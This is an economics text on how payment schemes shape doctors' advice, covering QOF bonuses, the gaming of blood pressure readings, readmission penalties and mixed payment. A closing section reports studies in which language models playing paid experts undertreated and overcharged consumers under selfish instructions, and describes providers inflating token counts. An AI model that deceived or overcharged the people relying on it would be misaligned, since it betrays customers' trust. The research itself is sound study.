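In *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) examined whether medical tasks compete, studying English family practices in 2011, seven years into a large bonus scheme. They found that some tasks made others easier and none made others harder. For example, a diabetic patient who comes in for one test can easily have another on the same visit. But practices had hired more nurses by then, so the tasks may have competed more when the scheme began. The tasks studied were also ones a payer can count, such as tests and asthma reviews,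 so the result gives little reassurance that bonuses don't take time away from listening to patients.

### Rewarding actions or outcomes

A payer can reward a recommended action, such as screening a diabetic patient's eyes, or an outcome, such as the patient keeping her sight. Doctors control their actions, and the payer can observe them soon, so a bonus for actions depends less on luck and can be larger. But paying for actions is close to paying for services, and gives doctors a reason to screen people who will gain little from it. An outcome bonus leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, but it makes patients with a poor prognosis unprofitable. Targets for caesarean rates have a similar weakness, because they take little account of which women need surgery.

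Many schemes reward intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure, which matters mainly because it predicts strokes and heart attacks. The UK's bonus scheme for family practices originally had 99 points for diabetes care. According to *Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Management and Pay-for-Performance in the UK*, 50 were for reaching targets for blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol. The other 49 were for recording 14 actions, including eye screening (5 points) and asking whether the patient smoked (3 points).

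A bonus for meeting a blood pressure target can lead to overtreatment. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported Iona Heath's argument that the scheme's target of 150/90 drove doctors to medicate many people with mildly raised pressure. A Cochrane review of treating such people had found no reduction in deaths or illnesses. British guidance has since moved toward treatment, and now recommends offering tablets to people under 80 with persistently mildly raised pressure if their ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is at least 10 percent. A doctor who prescribes for the bonus may therefore also be following the guidance. She induces demand, in McGuire's sense, only if she thinks the patient would be better off without the tablets.

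### The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework

The UK scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), began in April 2004 with more than 150 indicators and at first provided 20 to 25 percent of family practices' income. A practice earns nothing for an indicator until the share of its patients who meet the standard passes a lower threshold, and the payment stops rising once the share reaches an upper one. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* notes that the maximum payment for an indicator broadly reflects the work involved, not the expected health gain. For one blood pressure target, payment started at 40 percent of patients and stopped rising at 77 percent. A practice at 77 percent earned nothing more for helping the remaining patients meet the target, though they may have been the hardest to treat.

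The government dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland dropped all the payments in 2016, so researchers could study the effects of both introducing and removing the bonuses. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 11 studies. The table shows the median change in recorded quality, in percentage points, compared with the level expected from earlier trends.

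| Type of care | Bonus introduced: after 1 year | After 3 years | Bonus withdrawn: after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple actions, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex actions, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
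| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

The bonuses appear to have sped up improvements that were already under way, and after three years most care was little better than it would have been anyway. This comparison may understate their effect because it assumes that quality would have kept rising at the old rate, which becomes harder as quality nears 100 percent. The falls after the bonuses were withdrawn are easier to interpret because recorded quality had been steady beforehand. They can't be read as a simple reversal of the gains, though, because the two halves of the table mostly cover different indicators. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both introduction and withdrawal, quality was 1.4 points above the trend three years after the bonus was introduced and 3.9 points below it three years after the bonus was withdrawn.

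All these figures come from what practices recorded. A nurse who no longer earns anything for ticking a box may still give the advice and leave the box empty. Ho and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the largest falls, such as the one in recorded advice about pregnancy for women with epilepsy. The outcome figures are affected too. The QOF counts a missing blood pressure reading as a missed target, so if a practice stops measuring, its patients' blood pressure appears to get worse even if it hasn't changed.

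There are some signs of better care. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent had fallen by 7.7 percent relative to unrelated admissions, although other programmes with the same aim may have contributed. But deaths from the conditions the scheme covered fell no faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

Unrewarded care suffered slightly, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. After three years, 19 indicators that never carried a bonus were 1.9 points below their earlier trend. Patients also found it slightly harder to see the same doctor each time, and many practice staff said they paid less attention to patients' own concerns. But practices also extended some rewarded activities, including advice on giving up smoking, to patients outside the scheme.

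The QOF led practices to do and record more of what guidelines already recommended, and researchers can't fully separate changes in care from changes in recording. It is therefore weak evidence on whether bonuses make doctors' advice less self-serving.

### Blood pressure readings at the target

Blood pressure is easier to manipulate than most measures because it varies from minute to minute and the practice takes the reading itself. Wilding and colleagues (2022) used the records of 107,148 people to study what family doctors did when the QOF temporarily set a much stricter target for younger patients with high blood pressure.

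The doctors treated slightly more patients, with prescriptions for blood pressure drugs rising by 1.2 percentage points. Repeat measurements rose by 1.9 points overall, but by 8.8 points when the first reading missed the new target. The share of patients whom doctors exempted from the figures rose by 0.8 points, and the share recorded as exactly on the target rose by 3.1 points, to 16.6 percent.

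Repeating a high reading is often good medicine. *Current practice of usual clinic blood pressure measurement* notes that UK guidance tells doctors to measure again if the first reading is high, since nerves can raise it. But stopping as soon as a reading meets the target can be misleading. Suppose a patient's pressure averages 144, single readings vary around this with a standard deviation of 8, and the target is 140. The chance of meeting the target is 31 percent with one reading, 52 percent with up to two, and 67 percent with up to three, although her blood pressure is the same throughout.

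A reading on the target is not always a sign of cheating either, because doctors prefer round numbers. *Zero End-Digit Preference in Blood Pressure* (Chandel, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses New Zealand data in which nearly a third of 427,299 patients had a reading that ended in zero. Rounding to the nearest even number would be expected to produce a fifth. The rise of 3.1 points is therefore better evidence of gaming than the total of 16.6 percent. Ho and colleagues also report that readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year.

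A doctor who records a blood pressure of 142 as 140 to earn a bonus may also tell the patient that her blood pressure is fine. The bonus has then made the doctor's advice worse, and the patient may miss treatment she needs.

*Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* reports that after a local scheme introduced stricter targets and extra bonuses, the average upper reading of patients with high blood pressure rose by 1.8 points. Gaming doesn't easily explain this rise, because rounding readings down would have lowered the average.

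### Bonuses for clinics elsewhere

Cochrane's *Payment methods for outpatient care facilities*, a review of 21 studies published up to March 2016, found similarly modest effects in countries including the United States and Rwanda. It covered payments to clinics, whereas the 2021 Cochrane review covered payments to individual providers. When payers added bonuses to an existing payment method, clinics probably used recommended tests and treatments about 10 percent more often. Patients' blood pressure and cholesterol improved by about 1 percent at most, and the evidence for that was weaker.

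One study in the review bears more directly on inducement. Clinics that moved from fee-for-service to a fixed budget per patient, plus bonuses for prescribing fewer antibiotics and satisfying patients, prescribed about 16 percent fewer antibiotics. Doctors' advice may have become less self-serving, but the fixed budget had already removed the reward for extra services, so the reduction can't be attributed to the bonuses alone.

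### Penalties for readmissions

An American hospital that sent a patient home too soon could once expect another Medicare payment if she came back. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, part of the Affordable Care Act, was meant to change this. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients with certain conditions, initially heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, return within 30 days. According to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, the maximum penalty rose from 1 percent of a hospital's basic Medicare inpatient payments to 3 percent by 2015.

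MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example of how strong the incentive can be. A hospital is expected to have 20 readmissions but has 22, after adjustment for how ill its patients are. At $10,000 each, the two extra readmissions cost Medicare $20,000. When the national readmission rate is 20 percent, the penalty formula multiplies this cost by five, so the hospital loses $100,000. A hospital at or below its expected number pays no penalty and gains nothing by improving further.

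*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) found that hospitals' responses to the penalties accounted for two thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period, and that deaths after heart attacks also fell. Another Medicare scheme, introduced at about the same time, soon began to reward hospitals for lower mortality from the same conditions. It is unlikely to explain the fall in deaths, because research by Ashish Jha, reported in Harvard Magazine's *Are Hospital Pay-for-Performance Programs Failing?*, found that it had no effect on mortality.

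Better care explained only about half of the fall in readmissions that Gupta attributed to the penalties. The rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reports that admissions fell substantially among returning patients who could trigger a penalty, but not among those who couldn't. It also reports suggestive evidence that this harmed the patients affected. An emergency doctor who sends such a patient home to protect the hospital's figures is giving self-serving advice that leads to too little care rather than too much.

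In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) dispute that the penalties had much effect. Gupta's method assumes that hospitals with high and low readmission rates in 2006–07 followed the same trend until the penalties arrived. Ziedan and Kaestner found that for heart attack and heart failure, the two groups were moving apart before then. The assumption held only for pneumonia. They did not run this test on deaths, but their finding for heart attacks weakens Gupta's result on heart attack deaths.

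Using their own method, they tested whether readmissions fell more as the penalty grew, starting from the point where a hospital's rate exceeds the expected one, and found little effect. This comparison could miss a real improvement, because a hospital just below that point also has reason to worry about next year's penalty. They also argue that a large effect is implausible, because MedPAC judged only 11 percent of readmissions preventable, and two thirds of them happen more than a week after discharge, when the hospital has little influence. Gupta, David and Kim, in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, found that a home nursing company gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the extra care does not seem to have kept more of them out of hospital.

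Part of the improvement in the official figures came from changes in record-keeping. When hospitals record more of a patient's other illnesses, the patient's expected risk of readmission rises, and the adjusted rate falls even if just as many patients return. Ziedan and Kaestner cite a 2019 study by Christopher Ody and colleagues, which attributed much of the fall in adjusted rates after 2011 to a change in how electronic claims recorded these illnesses, which need not have involved cheating. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary, adds that the adjustment is easy to game and does not account for frailty.

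Because of such gaps, the penalties partly punish hospitals for the patients they serve, and better care can do little to reduce that part of the penalty. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study in which differences between patients, including income, education and ability to think clearly, explained nearly half of the gap in readmission rates between hospitals. In 2014 Medicare fined 2,600 hospitals a total of $428 million, and the fines fell most heavily on hospitals in disadvantaged communities.

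Some researchers feared that the penalties were causing deaths. After the penalties began, the death rate in the month after discharge among white patients with heart failure was 0.67 percentage points higher than expected from earlier trends, according to *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*. There was no clear increase among Black patients with heart failure, or in either group for pneumonia. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths after discharge had begun to rise years before the programme and did not rise faster once it started. Overall, there is only weak evidence that the penalties either caused deaths or prevented many.

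### Report cards for heart surgeons

Publishing doctors' results can put pressure on them even without a bonus, because patients and colleagues will see the results. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. A surgeon often knows about risks that the adjustment leaves out. If the estimate from a patient's records is a 3 percent risk of death but the surgeon thinks it is 10 percent, operating will probably hurt her rating. She can protect her rating by advising against surgery, even if the patient's chances are worse without it.

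*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in the two states with report cards to those elsewhere. It counted all of them, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons could not make the results look better by turning people away. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to their needs, but overall, spending rose and health got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

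Kolstad (2013) viewed the Pennsylvania report cards more favourably in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*. He separated surgeons' response to the effect on their profits from their response to learning how they compared with their peers. The response to peer comparison was four times as large, which suggests that many surgeons improved because they wanted to do their job well. Kolstad measured quality by adjusted deaths among patients who had surgery, so patient selection could bias his results more than those of Dranove and colleagues.

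The two findings are compatible because a surgeon can become better at operating and also more reluctant to operate on very sick patients. Showing surgeons their results privately might keep much of the improvement while giving them less reason to turn these patients away.

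## Mixed payment and checks that are not financial

Fees encourage too much care and fixed payments encourage too little, so a payer might combine them and hope that the two errors cancel out. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, worked out how much of each to use. Medicare had recently begun to pay hospitals a fixed price per DRG, and Ellis and McGuire feared that doctors would cut care too far.

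### The best mix for one doctor

In Ellis and McGuire's model, a doctor chooses how much hospital care, q, to give a fully insured patient who accepts whatever she recommends. The patient's benefit in dollars is B(q), and each unit of care costs the hospital c. The payer gives the hospital a fixed sum, a, and reimburses a share, r, of its costs. The doctor cares about both the patient and the hospital's profit, and a dollar of benefit to the patient counts for as much with her as α dollars of profit. She therefore chooses q to maximise

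a − (1 − r)cq + αB(q)

One more unit of care is worth αB′(q) to her and costs the hospital (1 − r)c. She stops when the two are equal:

αB′(q) = (1 − r)c

The best amount of care for society is the one at which another unit is worth exactly what it costs, so B′(q) = c. The doctor chooses this amount if 1 − r = α, so the payer should reimburse the share r = 1 − α.

If the payer reimburses all costs, the right side of the equation is zero, and the doctor continues until more care would do the patient no good. If the payer offers only a fixed price, she gives the right amount of care only if α = 1, meaning she weighs the patient and the hospital equally. Ellis and McGuire thought α was usually below 1, because doctors depend on hospitals for the resources they work with.

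Suppose that α is 0.7, a day in hospital costs $700, and the value of another day to the patient is 1,500 − 100q dollars after q days. The best length of stay is then eight days.

| Payment | What another day costs the hospital | Days the doctor chooses | Value lost through the wrong length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs reimbursed (r = 1) | $0 | 15 | $2,450 |
| Fixed price only (r = 0) | $700 | 5 | $450 |
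| Mixed (r = 0.3) | $490 | 8 | None |

A fixed price of $5,600 would just cover an eight-day stay that costs the hospital $700 a day. Under a mixed scheme, the payer could instead offer $3,920 plus $210 a day, which comes to the same total for eight days. The mixed scheme also weakens the incentive to select patients. With the fixed price, a hospital makes $4,900 on someone it admits unnecessarily for one day and loses $2,800 on someone who stays for twelve. With the mixed scheme, it makes $3,430 on the first patient and loses $1,960 on the second.

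### Why one rate does not suit every doctor

The formula gives a different answer for each value of α. The next table keeps the same patient and changes only the doctor.

| α | Days with a fixed price | Days with 30% of costs reimbursed | Share to reimburse for an eight-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 8 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 10.1 | 0% |

A payer that reimburses 30 percent of everyone's costs gets too little care from the first doctor and too much from the last two. It can't simply ask doctors for their α, but it might offer two contracts and let them choose. For example, a contract that reimburses 50 percent of costs and adds $2,800 suits the doctor with α = 0.5, while one that reimburses 10 percent and adds $5,040 suits the doctor with α = 0.9.

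But each doctor prefers the contract meant for the other. The less caring doctor takes the larger fixed sum, discharges the patient after 2.4 days and leaves the hospital with a profit of about $3,500. The more caring one takes the higher reimbursement, because it lets her keep the patient for 11 days at less cost to the hospital. Changing the fixed sums can't solve the problem, because a doctor who gives more care always gains more from a higher reimbursement rate. Any contract whose rate attracts the less caring doctor will therefore attract the more caring one even more.

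Ellis and McGuire suggested estimating α from behaviour. If a hospital must bear an extra dollar of each day's cost, a doctor with α = 0.7 should shorten stays 1.4 times as much as a fully informed patient would if charged that dollar. But fully informed patients are hard to find, and the method would give at best an average for a group of doctors. That average may also change with the payment scheme, since hospitals on fixed prices have a reason to prefer doctors with a low α.

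### Mixed payment in the laboratory

Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians*, tested mixed payment on 213 students, 32 of whom studied medicine. As in the earlier Bonn experiment, the students chose how many services to give imaginary patients. In the main groups, each student was paid first by pure fees or pure capitation and then by a mix of the two. One service too many did as much harm as one too few, so the two errors were comparable.

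Providing q services cost the students q²/10. If the students had always chosen what was best for the patient, they would have given an average of five services, and the average benefit would have been 10.33.

| Payment for q services | Most profitable number | Average number chosen | Average benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2q (pure fees) | 10 | 7.11 | 7.51 |
| 3.6 + 1.6q | 8 | 6.92 | 7.68 |
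| 6.4 + 1.2q | 6 | 5.50 | 9.44 |
| 8.4 + 0.8q | 4 | 4.67 | 9.68 |
| 9.6 + 0.4q | 2 | 3.66 | 8.27 |
| 10 (pure capitation) | 0 | 3.33 | 8.02 |

Every mix did better than the pure scheme it replaced, but the two that stayed close to a pure scheme helped very little. Students in control groups who worked only under a mix made similar choices, so the order of the schemes doesn't explain the improvement. The best mixes did well partly because Brosig-Koch and colleagues knew what the patients needed and could set the payments to make the most profitable number of services close to that, but a real payer knows much less about its patients.

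The students also varied widely in how much they cared about the patients. When their estimates are converted to Ellis and McGuire's scale, about 14 percent had an α of 0.05 or less, and 22 percent had an α above 0.43. These estimates are on the low side because many values of α fit a student who gives exactly the right care, and Brosig-Koch and colleagues recorded the smallest. Even so, no single reimbursement rate would have suited all the students.

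### Quebec's specialists

In 1999, Quebec offered hospital specialists a mix of salary and fees. Those who accepted received C$300 for each half-day of work, plus fees that averaged 41 percent of the normal rate. A department could join only if its doctors voted unanimously for it.

Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, compared 423 specialists who joined the mixed payment scheme with 1,697 who stayed on fees, and followed each doctor from 1996 to 2000. Joining reduced the number of services by 6.15 percent and the hours spent with patients by 2.57 percent. Doctors who joined spent 3.58 percent longer on each service and 7.9 percent longer on teaching and administration, which the old scheme had not paid for.

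A 6 percent fall is small for a 59 percent cut in fees. The average income of the doctors who joined also rose, from C$178,840 to C$200,760, while that of the doctors who stayed on fees hardly changed. In the standard model, a smaller margin and a higher income should both reduce inducement, so perhaps there had been little of it to begin with. Quebec's waiting lists were long, so specialists had plenty of work without it. But Dumont and colleagues could not count services that earned no fee under mixed payment, such as most follow-up visits, and doctors may have cut these by more.

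The doctors who joined had already been providing fewer services. Before the reform, they billed an average of C$112,540 a year at standard fees, compared with C$132,430 for those who stayed out. About 84 percent of neurosurgeons joined, but only 3 percent of gastroenterologists did. Paediatricians were to keep only 14 percent of their usual fees, yet 43 percent of them joined, probably because children take more time per service and the half-day payment compensated them for that time.

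In *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System*, Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2023) followed 320,441 patients from 1996 to 2016. In departments that joined the mixed system, patients stayed in hospital 0.75 days longer. Their risk of readmission within 30 days rose by 17.8 percent, and their risk of dying in the year after discharge rose by 6.2 percent. These results suggest the opposite of Dumont and colleagues' earlier suggestion that longer appointments might mean better care.

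These departments may have begun to take sicker patients, since a doctor paid a daily wage loses less by spending time on a difficult case. Echevin and colleagues adjusted for patients' other illnesses in some analyses, but hospital records don't capture everything that makes a patient sick. An earlier study of a single Quebec hospital, by two of the same economists, also found longer stays but no overall rise in readmissions. It is therefore uncertain whether the change harmed patients, but there is no good evidence that the extra time made them healthier.

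### Who chose capitation in Ontario

Ontario let its family doctors choose between several mixed payment schemes. According to Sweetman and Buckley (2014), in *Ontario's Experiment with Primary Care Reform*, the share paid by traditional fee-for-service fell from about 95 percent in 2000 to 28 percent in 2013. One popular option, "enhanced" fee-for-service, kept the full fees and added a yearly sum per patient worth about one office visit. Another, blended capitation, paid a yearly sum per patient worth about six visits but only 15 percent of the usual fee for core services.

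In *Physician Payment Contracts in the Presence of Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Kantarevic and Kralj (2015) studied 3,641 doctors who were all on enhanced fees in 2006/07. Both economists worked for the Ontario Medical Association, which represents the province's doctors. By 2013/14, 57 percent had switched to blended capitation, and they provided 13.4 fewer services a day than those who had stayed. But they had already provided 7.8 fewer before anyone switched, so only the remaining 5.6 could be an effect of the new contract. A simple comparison of the two groups in 2013/14 would have more than doubled the estimated effect.

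Doctors' choices matched their financial interests. If they had kept practising exactly as before, those who switched would have gained about C$45,000 on average, and those who stayed would have lost about C$33,000 by switching. Ontario therefore paid many doctors more for what they were already doing, much as Medicare did with the low-cost hospitals that stayed in its joint-replacement scheme. As in the example with two contracts, the doctors who provided the least care chose the largest fixed payment. Their patients may have been healthier or needed fewer visits to solve the same problems, so these doctors didn't necessarily care less about them. But a payer that sees only the number of services can't tell why a doctor provides less care.

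Blended capitation may have improved some kinds of care. *Quality and quantity in primary care mixed-payment models* (Kralj and Kantarevic, 2013) found that doctors who adopted it provided 6 to 7 percent fewer services a day but were 7 to 11 percent more likely to reach targets for preventive care. Early studies also found fewer referrals to specialists, but Western University (2018) reported that over a longer period referrals rose by more than 5 percent among doctors who switched. The C.D. Howe Institute (2021), a Canadian think tank, judged that the reforms cost a lot and had relatively limited effects.

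### Letters to doctors who prescribe a lot

A payer or regulator can also send letters to doctors whose decisions look unusual, without changing their pay. Currie and colleagues review several experiments with such letters.

In the first, high prescribers of opioids, amphetamines and barbiturates to Medicare patients received a letter stating that they prescribed much more than their peers. It resembled the billing comparisons that Medicare routinely sends and mentioned no penalty. The letter had no detectable effect, even on doctors who had been under investigation for fraud.

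Some of the same researchers then wrote to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine, an antipsychotic. This time they sent three letters. Over nine months, these doctors prescribed 11.1 percent fewer days of the drug than a control group, and the reduction lasted at least two years. In Finland, a warning letter to doctors who gave new patients large numbers of paracetamol-codeine pills cut the number of pills by 12.8 percent.

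All three letters gave doctors much the same information about themselves, so the information alone doesn't easily explain why only two of the letters worked. Currie and colleagues suggest that a series of letters, or a kind of letter doctors rarely receive, may carry an implied threat because it shows an authority is watching. But the trials also involved different drugs, and doctors may find it harder to take a patient off opioids than to stop prescribing quetiapine for a complaint it barely helps.

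A Californian experiment came closer to testing the effect of information alone. Researchers identified people who had died of prescription opioid overdoses, found the doctors who had prescribed the drugs, and told some of them about the death. Over the next three months, the doctors who were told prescribed 9.7 percent less opioid medicine, measured by strength. The researchers did not write on behalf of a regulator, and many of the doctors probably hadn't known about the death, since American doctors often never learn why a patient stopped coming. But a doctor might still have worried about a lawsuit or an investigation once she learned that someone had connected her prescription to a death.

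It matters whether the quetiapine letters worked by informing doctors or by threatening them. Information changes what a doctor believes, so it can correct an honest mistake, which is not inducement. A threat discourages prescribing whatever the doctor believes, so it can also restrain one who knows that the drug is useless, but it may frighten a good doctor into withholding it from a patient who needs it. The letters seem to have avoided this problem. The researchers found no harm to patients' health, and prescriptions fell most for patients with the weakest reasons to take the drug, so the doctors evidently knew which prescriptions were easiest to give up.

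Doctors can also overreact to information. In 2004 the US drug regulator warned that a common class of antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and young adults. A later study found that a quarter of French doctors stopped prescribing these drugs altogether, and that prescriptions of similar drugs fell.

None of these experiments shows whether a letter would persuade doctors to cut back on a service that earns them a fee. Doctors seldom earn a margin on tablets that a pharmacy sells, so they lose almost no income by prescribing less quetiapine, whereas a surgeon paid per operation loses income with each one not performed.

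### Reviewing the decision itself

Currie and colleagues conclude that when results depend partly on luck, neither adjusting fees nor paying for outcomes is likely to produce the best care. They argue that payers need to measure whether the treatment was appropriate and how much it contributed to the outcome, and base rewards on those measurements. Suppose one surgeon operates on a knee that needed it and the patient gets an infection, while another operates on a knee that would have healed anyway and the patient does well. A fee for the operation pays both surgeons the same, and a bonus for good outcomes goes only to the second, whose operation was unnecessary. A reviewer who judged each decision by what the surgeon knew at the time would reward the first.

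The study of radiologists could count missed cases of pneumonia because those patients tended to come back. Operations are harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without them, such as how a vaginal birth would have gone in place of a caesarean.

Reviewers therefore need a standard such as a clinical guideline. One study that Currie and colleagues describe looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and estimated that following the guidelines on blood thinners more closely could have prevented 24 percent more strokes. Differences between patients did not seem to justify the doctors' decisions to depart from the guidelines. But guidelines can be wrong. American guidelines left breast screening between the ages of 40 and 50 to each woman and her doctor, while Canada advised against it for women without symptoms. In a Canadian trial, some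 women got screened whether or not the trial offered it, and 36 percent of the cancers found in this group would never have caused symptoms. A reviewer who followed the American guidelines would not have objected to the screening.

Currie and colleagues don't estimate the cost of such reviews, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a surgeon performs 300 operations a year, 60 of them unnecessary, and earns $400 extra from each. The payer has an expert review one operation in ten at $100 per file, for a total of $3,000. The expert recognises 80 percent of the unnecessary operations but also wrongly objects to 5 percent of the necessary ones. On average, she objects to 4.8 unnecessary operations and 1.2 necessary ones, so a fifth of her objections are mistaken.

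The penalty has to be $5,000 for the surgeon to gain nothing from a needless operation, because she has only an 8 percent chance of paying it. The payer could review one operation in a hundred for $300 a year, but the penalty would then have to be $50,000, and the payer would occasionally charge it to an honest surgeon by mistake. More reviews take more of experts' time, but they allow smaller penalties.

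The expert will also make most of her mistakes in close cases, where payment influences doctors most. She relies on the surgeon's own file, and a surgeon who expects a review can exaggerate the patient's pain. If she reads only the files of patients who had an operation, she will miss those who needed one but were sent home with exercises. To catch undertreatment under capitation or a fixed price, the payer would also have to review patients who did not have an operation.

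## AI services paid per use or per result

The company that sells or runs an AI system has income to protect, though the system itself does not, and the company usually writes the system's instructions. A business or patient who buys advice from the system can therefore face the same problem as the woman with the painful knee.

### Language models as paid experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested language models in a laboratory market that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter designed for people. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Each expert posts a price for each treatment before the consumers choose. A solved problem is worth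 10 points to the consumer, who pays even if the treatment fails. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

Erlei ran three versions of the market. In the first, an expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In the second, consumers could verify the treatment, so the expert had to charge the price of the treatment given but could still choose the wrong treatment. In the third, the expert was liable for solving the problem, which ruled out undertreatment but still allowed overtreatment and overcharging.

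The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Its instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told it to find a strategy and plan ahead. Some versions also told the AI expert to maximise its own payoff, to maximise both players' total payoff, or to care only about fairness.

When AI models played both sides, no consumer approached an expert unless the expert was liable. Without any rules, experts told to maximise their own payoff always planned to undertreat and overcharge, and experts with no stated goal often did. Experts told to maximise the total payoff mostly treated consumers honestly in the first two versions of the market. But under liability they overcharged 92 percent of the time, because overcharging moves money between the players without changing the total.

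About 300 people also played the expert. They overcharged in 15 to 20 percent of cases, though roughly 30 percent of them planned to cheat at least one consumer. With no rules, 66 percent of human consumers approached a human expert, but 44 to 50 percent approached an AI expert. A group of four consumers earned 7.4 points with human experts and at most 3.6 with AI experts, while human experts earned 3.2 points and AI experts at least 5.2. But Erlei had told the model to care only about the expert's payoff, whereas the people were free to follow their conscience. The comparison therefore measures what a seller can gain by giving a model selfish instructions, and is weaker evidence of how models treat customers without them.

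After seeing records of human play, the model charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one when treatment was verifiable, a margin of 2 on either. In theory, equal margins produce honest advice. Human consumers approached the model as often as they approached human experts, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment. It earned the same margin either way, and its instructions gave it no reason to choose the right treatment.

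Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the model. Most did, and more did when they could choose its goal. With no rules, showing consumers that goal raised the share of experts who chose a total-payoff AI from 20 to 58 percent and cut the share who chose a selfish one from 53 to 11 percent. The market then produced 74 percent of its potential income, compared with 52 percent when the goals were hidden and 61 percent in the all-human market. Consumers in the experiment always saw the AI's real goal, but a real customer would have to trust the seller's description of the instructions or pay someone to check it.

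In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the all-AI market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and let the same agents trade for 16 rounds. The table gives fraud rates when consumers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next. The human figures come from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experiment.

| Expert | Undertreatment, no rules | Overcharging, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiable treatment |
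|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | 3% |

These people cheated far more than those in Erlei's online experiment, so the gap between human and AI experts depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. In the market without rules, selfish experts had no reason to overtreat because they could provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Experts told to be fair, however, overtreated some consumers.

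The AI consumers were easy to exploit. Once prices had fallen far enough, nearly all of them bought, without considering which treatment was most profitable for the seller at those prices. Over 16 rounds without rules, letting consumers recognise sellers who had cheated them before cut consumers' income from 160 to 55 when sellers were selfish, but raised it from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated goal. Sellers with the total-payoff goal treated consumers well, but without rules they charged so little that they lost money.

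Both studies used artificial games, and telling a model to find a strategy may encourage calculated cheating. Other models may behave differently. Still, in the 2026 study, one sentence of instructions changed undertreatment from nearly always to almost never. Hospitals can pressure their surgeons, but they have far less control than this over their surgeons' conscience.

### Paying per token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. This resembles fee-for-service, with a very small unit of service. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), payment per token can encourage wordy answers, while a subscription can encourage the provider to save money by lowering quality. Fee-for-service and capitation give doctors similarly opposed incentives. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes another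 way to cut costs, in which the provider overcharges customers by secretly using a cheaper model than they expect.

A provider can also overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider can do this even when the customer sees the whole answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. The word "Damascus", for example, might be two tokens or four. In tests on one small model, a dishonest provider could add up to 11.2 percent to the bill while reporting only plausible counts. Under two more restrictive settings for generating text, the figure fell to 1.8 and 0.28 percent. These results show that such overcharging could be profitable, but they are not evidence that any company does it.

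Competition might make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a lower price per token than an honest rival and recover the difference by reporting more tokens.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character instead. They look for a price that is the sum of the prices of the tokens and gives the provider no reason to misreport how the text was split. Every single character is also a token, so the provider could report any answer one character at a time. If this must earn the same as an honest report, the price of a longer token has to equal the sum of the prices of its characters. When all characters cost the same, the only such rule is

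price of an answer = number of characters × price per character

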